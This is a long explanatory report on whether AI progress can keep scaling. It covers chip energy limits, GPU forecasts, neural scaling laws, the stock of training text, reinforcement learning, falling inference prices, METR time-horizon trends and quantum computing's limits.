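The energy needed to read memory and do arithmetic varies between chips, but the gap between the two is too large for that to matter much. Take a language model with 100 billion weights (adjustable settings), stored as 16-bit numbers. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip must read every weight, which takes about 8 joules, and then do a multiplication and an addition with each, which takes about 0.03 joules. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it hundreds of times. Training also reuses weights, across many examples.

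Shrinking transistors does little to close the gap, because the energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends on the wire's length. The capacitance of on-chip wiring has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, according to industry roadmaps that Ho and colleagues checked. At 0.7 volts, sending a bit along a centimetre of wire takes about one picojoule, however small the transistors at its ends are. Memory has also improved more slowly than calculation speed, which doubles about every 2.3 years, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference that summarises Epoch AI's hardware data.

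The main remedy is to shorten the distance data travels. Chipmakers place stacks of memory beside the processor in the same package, or put more memory on the processor itself. IBM built an AI accelerator into its mainframe processors, and its engineer Jacobi explained why in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*: "We can access the data where it already lives."

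### Where recent GPU gains come from

AI chips have improved much faster than the transistors inside them. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that their speed in 16-bit operations rose 36% a year. The energy efficiency of the best chips rose about as fast, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). TSMC now offers a power saving of 25–30% every three years, which raises energy efficiency by only 10–13% a year. If AI chips kept becoming 40% more efficient each year, manufacturing would therefore supply about a third of the gain (on a logarithmic scale, since the gains from manufacturing and design multiply), and design would have to supply the rest.

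Rahman's 36% is based on 16-bit performance, so it excludes the additional gains from shorter number formats. It reflects more and better transistors, larger chips and circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic. There is still room for specialisation. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has at least 49,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can perform per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. The rest handle control, storage and other work, some of which is essential to any useful chip.

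TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and GB300 on versions of its 5-nanometre process, so comparing them gives an idea of how much design alone can improve a chip. Epoch AI compares chips using an index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that includes memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent has a long text already in memory and adds a little to it. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s on this index, although its lead in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. But the GB300 contains two large pieces of silicon where the H200 has one, and draws about twice the power. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

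Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, to bring a 2.2-fold gain per GPU. Other estimates of the same step differ enormously:

- In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Vera Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*.
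- Nvidia's preliminary results for serving AI agents show more than ten times the throughput per watt at the same response speed.
- Koparkar, in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026), reports Nvidia's own measurements of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on agents that write code.

The largest figures come from tasks with long texts and demanding response times, where the older system spends much of its time waiting for memory. Removing that bottleneck can produce a huge gain, but only once. For training, which depends mostly on raw calculation, a twofold gain per GPU is the better guide. Part of any apparent hardware gain may also come from software, since better software alone made the same Nvidia hardware 20–85% faster in the MLPerf training tests, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

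### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient a conventional chip could ever become. They consider operations on 4-bit numbers, which take the least energy of the formats neural networks commonly use, and add up the energy each operation needs to switch transistors and charge wires.

The estimate for transistors starts from the Landauer limit and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude so that a stored bit stays reliable. The resulting range, which also allows for other published estimates, is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch in any cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. The maximum of 3,000 allows for control circuits and for transistors that switch more often.

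The energy used by the wires is their capacitance per metre multiplied by the length of each wire, the number of wires and the voltage squared. The paper assumes that capacitance could fall as much as tenfold, the average wire could shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and the voltage could fall to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the paper argues that correcting the resulting errors would take more energy than the low voltage would save. Other researchers find that energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts, because transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages and so waste more energy through leakage. One group puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

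At the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each use roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Leakage adds so little in modern transistors that the estimate omits it. Thousands of random combinations drawn from the ranges gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five.

To compare their estimate with real chips, Ho and colleagues divided it by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations. This gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 200 times the 1.4 × 10¹² that an H100 achieves. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the possible further improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold. That range covers about one standard deviation either side of the central estimate, so even if their model is right, there is roughly a one in three chance that the true limit lies outside it.

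Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take 21 years, and the 50- to 1,000-fold range would take 15 to 27 years. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for the best AI chips, a 200-fold improvement would take 16 years. Some of that improvement has already come since the H100. Meta's in-house accelerator reached 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in Epoch AI's 2024 comparison, which leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which is regularly updated, still gives a 40% yearly gain. If that has held since 2024, the best chips at the end of 2026 would reach about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. That would leave room for about a 70-fold improvement, which would take some 13 years at the same pace.

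The estimate may be too generous, because it treats wires inside the arithmetic unit as typical and so ignores the energy needed to fetch data from main memory. At the ceiling, a 16-bit operation would use about 0.0034 picojoules. DRAM now uses 80 picojoules per number, so a chip would have to use each number it fetched more than 23,000 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetching. Conventional chips can approach the ceiling only if memory also improves enormously. However, the authors call the work a first pass, and it excludes reversible circuits, analogue circuits, optical links and designs that calculate inside the memory, any of which could get around the limit.

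A ceiling on efficiency does not directly limit the price of computing, since electricity is still a small part of the cost. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even in the unrealistic case that chips became free and reached the ceiling, the same calculations would cost about 2,300 times less, enough to offset less than five years of growth in frontier training compute at its present fivefold a year. Energy sets a looser limit. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the ceiling, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ operations, about ten billion times what GPT-4 took to train. At fivefold a year, training compute would grow by that factor in about 14 years.

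### An older forecast that GPU progress would stop by 2035

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast a much more abrupt end to progress. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the differences in speed. It then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, close to the size of a silicon atom, and each core would need some minimum number of transistors. The median date for reaching the transistor size limit was 2030, and for the core limit 2033. Progress in GPUs of the present type would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

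The forecast's window has not opened yet, so nobody can say its timing was wrong. But one of its main inputs has already turned out to be a poor measure. The researchers used the generation's name, such as "7 nm", as the transistor's size because the two had moved together in the past. Their median estimate for the smallest possible value was 1.5 nanometres, which the A14 generation (1.4 nanometres by name) is due to pass in 2028. Imec's roadmap continues through names far below 0.7 nanometres because the real dimensions are many times larger. The measure also causes an error in the other direction. Each new name now brings a much smaller gain in density than it did in the years the researchers' data covers, so their model would overestimate the speed of chips in those later generations.

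The predicted speed has held up better. Nvidia has announced a GPU for 2028, Rubin HPC, with over 50,000 cores, slightly less than double the number in the standard Rubin chip (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If each core performs two operations per cycle at the H100's clock speed, the chip would reach about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, near the bottom of the range where the model predicts progress will end. The researchers left out 3D designs and measured performance without the special matrix circuits that do most AI calculations. The model therefore omits much of what has improved AI chips since 2021, including the memory improvements behind the GB300's eightfold gain.

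## Do the scaling laws of neural networks still hold, and what do they demand?

Cheaper arithmetic helps AI only if neural networks improve when they get more of it. Neural scaling laws describe that improvement. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs to predict a network's error from its compute, data and size. The basic form is

L = L∞ + k / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can push the loss below, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor, and it is small for language models.

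Researchers measure loss by running a model on real text and recording the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

### The 2020 law and its correction

OpenAI's law comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all present language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters (adjustable settings) from 768 to 1.5 billion and the data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the network's shape, which had little effect. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

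Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute when the other two were not limiting the model. The exponents were −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The formulas included no minimum loss, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that loss would have to level off before it reached zero.

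They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, of which 2 make the prediction and about 4 work out how to adjust the parameters. The compute is therefore about 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built ever larger models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

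Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for several different lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute.
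2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. The loss formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size.
3. They fitted a formula with a floor, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all the runs together.

In the three estimates, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the earlier work. Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large.

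Much of the disagreement came from how the earlier team trained its models. A training run begins with large adjustments and shrinks them on a schedule so that the network settles. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and used the loss partway through to estimate what shorter training could achieve. But a network partway through a long schedule has not settled yet, so it does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than the later team's.

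Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on almost every test. A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed the data and criticised the third method. That method's published confidence interval for the exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, which is implausibly narrow for a few hundred runs. The second method's interval was 0.462 to 0.534. The finding that size and data should grow together does not depend on the third method.

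Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. It minimises loss for a given amount of training computation, but leaves out the computation needed to run the model afterwards. A model half the size needs about half as much computation for each token it produces, so a developer who expects heavy use may need less in total by training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

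### What the exponent demands

Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 shows how steeply the required compute rises as loss falls, though it is out of date as a guide to any particular model. If loss has no floor, cutting it to a fraction f of its old value takes f^(−1/0.05) = f^(−20) times the compute. The last column of the table uses the present fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute.

| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls by | Years of growth at fivefold a year |
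|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 8.6 |

A machine a thousand times better than today's would therefore cut the loss by less than a third. If spending stayed flat and chips improved 1.49-fold a year, halving the loss would take about 35 years. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on the economics of AI, drew attention to the millionfold increase in computation needed to halve the loss. He argued that the charts companies present as evidence of impressive scaling also show how poor the returns are.

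A floor on the loss makes some of these targets impossible. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the floor is about 1.7, and the part of the loss above it falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. For a model with a loss of 2.0, tenfold compute would shrink the 0.3 above the floor to about 0.21, and no amount of compute would halve the total loss. The tenfold increase would cut the total by 4.5%, to 1.91, whereas Kaplan's formula predicts a cut of 11%. The two formulas have nearly the same slope at a loss of about 2.5, close to that of the largest models in the 2020 study, and diverge below it. Data from around that loss can therefore fit both formulas, and larger models are needed to distinguish them.

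### Why small cuts in loss matter

Chinchilla and Gopher also give a rough idea of how much a small cut in loss improves a model's answers. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss was 1.97 and Gopher's was 2.05, a difference of about 4%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer mistakes. Under Kaplan's formula, cutting loss by 4% takes a little over twice the compute.

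One reason is that loss is an average per token, and small differences accumulate over a long text. With a difference of 0.08 per prediction, Chinchilla gives the actual text a probability about 10³⁴ times higher than Gopher does after a thousand predictions. Much of the average also comes from tokens that every good model predicts easily or that none can predict, such as an unfamiliar name. Only some tokens require knowledge or reasoning, so a large improvement on them may barely change the average.

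Loss is only loosely linked to ability, however. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla's training data was more than four times as large as Gopher's and may have included some of the Wikipedia test text, so Hoffmann and colleagues relied more on tests such as MMLU. A scaling law predicts loss on text similar to the training text, but not which abilities will improve or when.

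A fitted curve is not guaranteed to hold outside the range of its data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a study of deep learning theory, describes the scaling law as "a local empirical model", and the law's slope differs between experiments. Extrapolation worked well at first. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the 2020 study, and its loss was close to the predicted line. But the same study's advice about model size failed within two years. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed curvature in their own results, and had only two comparable models at large scale to check their predictions against.

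### The limit on human-written text

If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, the text a developer needs grows as the square root of compute. A developer who uses five times as much compute each year therefore needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times Chinchilla's training text.

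Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the square-root rule, the best model trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use all of it. That is 1,000 to 3,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4. At the present rate of growth, training runs would reach it four or five years after GPT-4's release in 2023, in 2027 or 2028. If the stock of text were three times larger or smaller, the date would move by only about a year and a half.

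The date is based on the assumption that developers put all their extra compute into larger models and fresh text, but they have other choices. They can train on the same text several times. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on each piece of text at most once, so their law does not cover repetition, and Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns whenever either data or model size stayed fixed while the other grew. Developers can also use images and video, text written by other models, or a form of training that needs problems with checkable answers instead of more human prose.

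### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps take compute every time someone uses the model, and writing more of them often improves the answer.

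The first such models made large gains on some tests. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) compares OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, with its earlier GPT-4o. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 74.4% and GPT-4o 9.3%, but o1 was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower. No pretraining law predicts a jump of that size from six times the compute. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, though, because o1 also had training that GPT-4o lacked.

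Progress has also sped up more broadly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. A separate Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning model appeared, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. Steady gains have still required multiplying compute. The index has risen in a straight line while training compute has grown fivefold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute has come with about 20 points. The index's scale is arbitrary, however, so 20 points at one level may not mean the same as 20 at another.

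The acceleration is narrower than it appears from the index. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress did not clearly speed up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives the most specific estimate of how reinforcement learning scales. It concludes that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises scores only about half as much as a tenfold increase in the length of reasoning. An improvement that takes 100 times as much reasoning would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate is based mainly on a few charts that the companies had published, mostly for mathematics and programming.

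Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it used such a small share. If it takes 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. If it takes half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of training compute, it therefore can't keep growing as fast as it did in the first few years, and can grow only about as fast as the total does.

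Longer reasoning poses a different economic problem because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but pays for reasoning each time someone asks a question. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog's account of the dispute, Ord concluded that harder problems would impose a lasting burden, while Epoch AI replied that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls too quickly for that. Both positions depend on which costs are compared.

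### Better methods and falling prices

Better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less compute. The clearest measurement comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the training time has dropped from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps that averaged about 4% each. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that a human contributor spends about 16 hours, worth $2,500, on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. It gave AI models an already optimised version to improve, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%.

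Under Kaplan's formula, 33 times the effective compute would cut loss by 16%. The contest probably overstates what the same effort would achieve on a frontier model, because contestants tune their methods to one small model and one target. But algorithmic gains multiply with hardware gains, so they ease the demand on chips just as a better chip would.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. Hardware gets cheaper by only about 1.49-fold a year, so the remaining factor of nearly nine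 must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

Other estimates vary widely, depending on the test and the level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fall 3-fold a year on one mathematics contest and 10- to 1,000-fold a year across benchmarks. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of reaching a new score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so the early fall would come more from shrinking premiums than from lower costs.

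These falls are consistent with the scaling laws. The laws predict what it will take to set a new record, and that can rise even while the cost of repeating an old result falls sharply.

### Are the returns falling?

The most widely cited evidence that returns remain strong is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 197 days since its data began. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, faster than the fivefold growth in training compute. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new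 set of harder tasks.

Individual measurements are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's interval for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. The trend could also reflect higher spending on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this by counting only successes that cost less than a set fraction of what it would have cost to pay a person. The horizon doubled about every three months even under the strictest limits. The check is imperfect, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

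Evidence from real work is less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. At a 50% success threshold, the agents' horizon on this work is still below about four hours, well short of 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks favour neat tasks whose answers a machine can check, and that the gap between benchmark projections and real work is growing. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and OpenAI had to estimate how long people would take. The gap is a good reason to distrust the absolute hours, but the success rates at least doubled in seven months, which does not suggest stagnation.

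Google DeepMind's October 2026 findings bear more directly on compute. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a news report on the company's safety assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, states that its internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and more compute, not to AI speeding up research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". This supports the view that more compute still improves models, but the evidence comes from one model and relies on the developer's own explanation.

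METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. It saw no strong diminishing returns, though the published version leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks. If research by AI is the cause, we can learn little from the trend about the return to training compute alone. Several inputs rose together at both companies, and neither has published the loss of its largest models, so outsiders cannot check whether the original power law still holds for them.

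Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, researchers at MIT, argued in 2025 that the scaling law's diminishing returns will erode the advantage of the largest models. Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another, and the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest attainable loss falls as compute to the power −0.15. If the smaller developer's model is 0.30 above that floor, the larger one's is 0.15 above it. After both multiply their compute by a thousand, the figures are about 0.11 and 0.05. The larger developer still has 100 times as much compute, but the gap in loss has shrunk by almost two-thirds.

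There is some evidence of this convergence. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. But if METR's trend is right, the frontier's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so small developers can stay a year behind while the gap between their models' time horizons and the frontier's, measured in hours of work, keeps widening.

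## Would quantum computers solve the scaling problem?

Quantum computers could reduce the number of steps in a calculation, whereas faster chips only carry out the same steps sooner. For a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, quantum computers need vastly fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers. For a much wider range of problems, they need about the square root of the usual number of steps, but each step is billions of times slower than an ordinary computer's. Nobody has yet found a quantum speed-up that would help in practice with training neural networks like those behind today's AI.

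### Qubits and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two such states, such as an atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, that can also be in a combination of both, called a superposition. Two numbers, the amplitudes of 0 and 1, describe the combination. Amplitudes can be negative and are, in general, complex numbers. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size, and destroys the combination. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. Fifty qubits therefore have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them.

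Putting every possible answer into superposition gains nothing by itself, as Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues explain in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996). Suppose a machine puts all 2ⁿ candidate answers into an equal superposition, checks each of them and then measures. The measurement returns one candidate at random, so the machine finds the right answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, the same as an ordinary computer that guesses once. Popular accounts often conclude that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. Aaronson warns against this at the top of his blog, for example above *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, where he writes that quantum computers "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel."

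To do better, an algorithm has to use interference, in which amplitudes of opposite sign cancel and amplitudes of the same sign add up. A search among four candidates, one of them right, shows how this works:

1. Each candidate starts with amplitude 1/2. The squares add up to 1, as probabilities must.
2. The machine checks all four candidates in superposition, and the check flips the sign of the right one, giving 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. The average is now 1/4.
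3. The machine reflects every amplitude about that average, so that an amplitude x becomes 2 × 1/4 − x. The three wrong candidates go to 0 and the right one goes to 1.

A measurement now gives the right answer with certainty after one check, while an ordinary computer might need three. This is the smallest case of the search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996.

Some problems allow a much more favourable pattern of cancellation. Suppose a function hides a string of n bits. Given another n-bit string as input, it reports only whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. An ordinary computer must query the function n times to recover the hidden string, while a quantum computer needs one query, according to the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025).

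### Large gains for problems with structure

Shor's factoring algorithm uses interference to find a repeating pattern. To factor a number N, it works as follows:

1. Pick a number a smaller than N that shares no factor with it. The remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by N eventually repeat, with some period r.
2. Put a group of qubits into a superposition of many exponents, and calculate the remainder for each.
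3. Apply the quantum Fourier transform, an operation that makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal r.
4. Measure the qubits, work out r and use it to find the factors. If r is even, a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1 usually each share a factor with N.

For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r = 4. Then 7² − 1 = 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 7² + 1 = 50 shares the factor 5. Ordinary computers can do every part of this efficiently except finding the period when N is very large. Governments are replacing RSA, a widely used form of encryption, because its security depends on factoring being difficult.

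Quantum computers offer a similar gain in simulating matter. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in the early 1980s that the time and memory an ordinary computer needs to simulate quantum mechanics seem to grow exponentially with the size of the system. Describing a hundred interacting particles with two states each can take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, numbers called amplitudes. No ordinary computer could store them all, but a quantum computer could represent the particles with 100 qubits. Ordinary methods can avoid storing every amplitude when the particles are weakly entangled (when each can nearly be described on its own), so the quantum advantage is largest for strongly entangled systems.

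Computer scientists believe that finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary system is hard even for quantum computers, according to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025). Quantum computers can efficiently simulate cooling a system to a local minimum, a state whose energy small changes cannot lower. This task is provably hard for ordinary computers, unless they can efficiently solve everything that quantum computers can.

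### Why search gains only a square root

Grover's algorithm repeats the flip and the reflection. With N candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/√N, and at first each round adds about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude. After about 0.79 × √N rounds, measuring almost certainly gives the right answer. For a million candidates, that is about 785 rounds, compared with an average of half a million checks on an ordinary computer.

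Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it treats the check as a black box. Such an algorithm can submit candidates, or superpositions of them, and learn which are right, but knows nothing else about the problem. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Run the algorithm for T steps on a problem with no right answer. At each step it divides its attention among the candidates, in shares that add up to at most 1.
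2. Over T steps, the shares add up to at most T. Since there are 2ⁿ candidates, at least one gets a total share of T/2ⁿ or less.
3. Now make that neglected candidate the right answer. This can change the machine's final state by a distance of at most √(T × T/2ⁿ), which is T/2^(n/2).
4. To notice the change reliably, the algorithm needs this distance to be larger than some fixed number. T must therefore be at least proportional to 2^(n/2).

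The theorem leaves open whether a quantum computer could solve NP-complete problems efficiently by exploiting their structure, but no one has found a way to do so. Ordinary algorithms also exploit structure, so they can sometimes be faster than Grover's algorithm, which takes about the square root of the brute-force search time. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes OpenAI's new algorithm for 3-SAT, whose running time grows more slowly than Grover's 2^(n/2).

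Larger gains are possible for some other black-box problems, but these are also limited. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* explains a 2020 result on functions that have an answer for every possible input. If a quantum computer needs Q queries to such a function's input, an ordinary computer needs at most a number proportional to Q⁴. The best earlier limit, from 1998, was proportional to Q⁶.

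### Does physics allow exponentially better computers?

Ordinary models of computation can all simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. The extended Church–Turing thesis says that an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers can simulate any physically possible computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the thesis is true, no new kind of machine can solve in polynomial time a problem that takes such a computer exponential time.

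Quantum computers are the most serious challenge to the extended Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is false if factoring is hard for ordinary computers and engineers can build large quantum computers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A proof that quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that ordinary ones can't would also show that computers can solve more problems with polynomial memory than in polynomial time, which is another major open problem. Quantum computers don't contradict the original Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what machines can compute at all, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by tracking every amplitude. This simulation usually takes exponentially long.

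Experiments have added evidence that quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones on some tasks. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a circuit on 70 logical qubits, which are reliable qubits that error correction builds out of less reliable ones. The machine took about 15 minutes to draw random samples from a distribution that ordinary computers cannot practically reproduce. The circuit's design also let the team estimate how accurately it had run, which earlier experiments of this type could not do without strong assumptions. But no single experiment can show how the required resources grow with problem size, and better methods on ordinary computers sometimes catch up. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) describes a quantum simulation of a magnet that outperformed brute-force methods, until other researchers reproduced its results on ordinary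 computers by exploiting the problem's structure.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential gains from quantum computers need special structure in the input. Turturean (2026) proved this in November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. A non-public Anthropic model produced the mathematics at the startup Physical Superintelligence, where Turturean works, and the program Lean checked the proof. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof.

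Suppose that a quantum algorithm makes T queries to its input, and answers yes with a probability that depends on the input. This probability is a polynomial in the input bits, with a degree of at most 2T and a value that always lies between 0 and 1. Turturean proved that if such a polynomial varies appreciably from one input to another, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore read that bit, look for the most influential of the remaining bits, and repeat until the probability hardly varies any more. For all but a fraction δ of inputs, this gives the quantum computer's probability to within ε after at most

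(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸) queries

This number is polynomial in T but far too large to be practical. For T = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 6.6 × 10⁴². The theorem limits how the gain can grow but doesn't provide a practical way to replace quantum computers.

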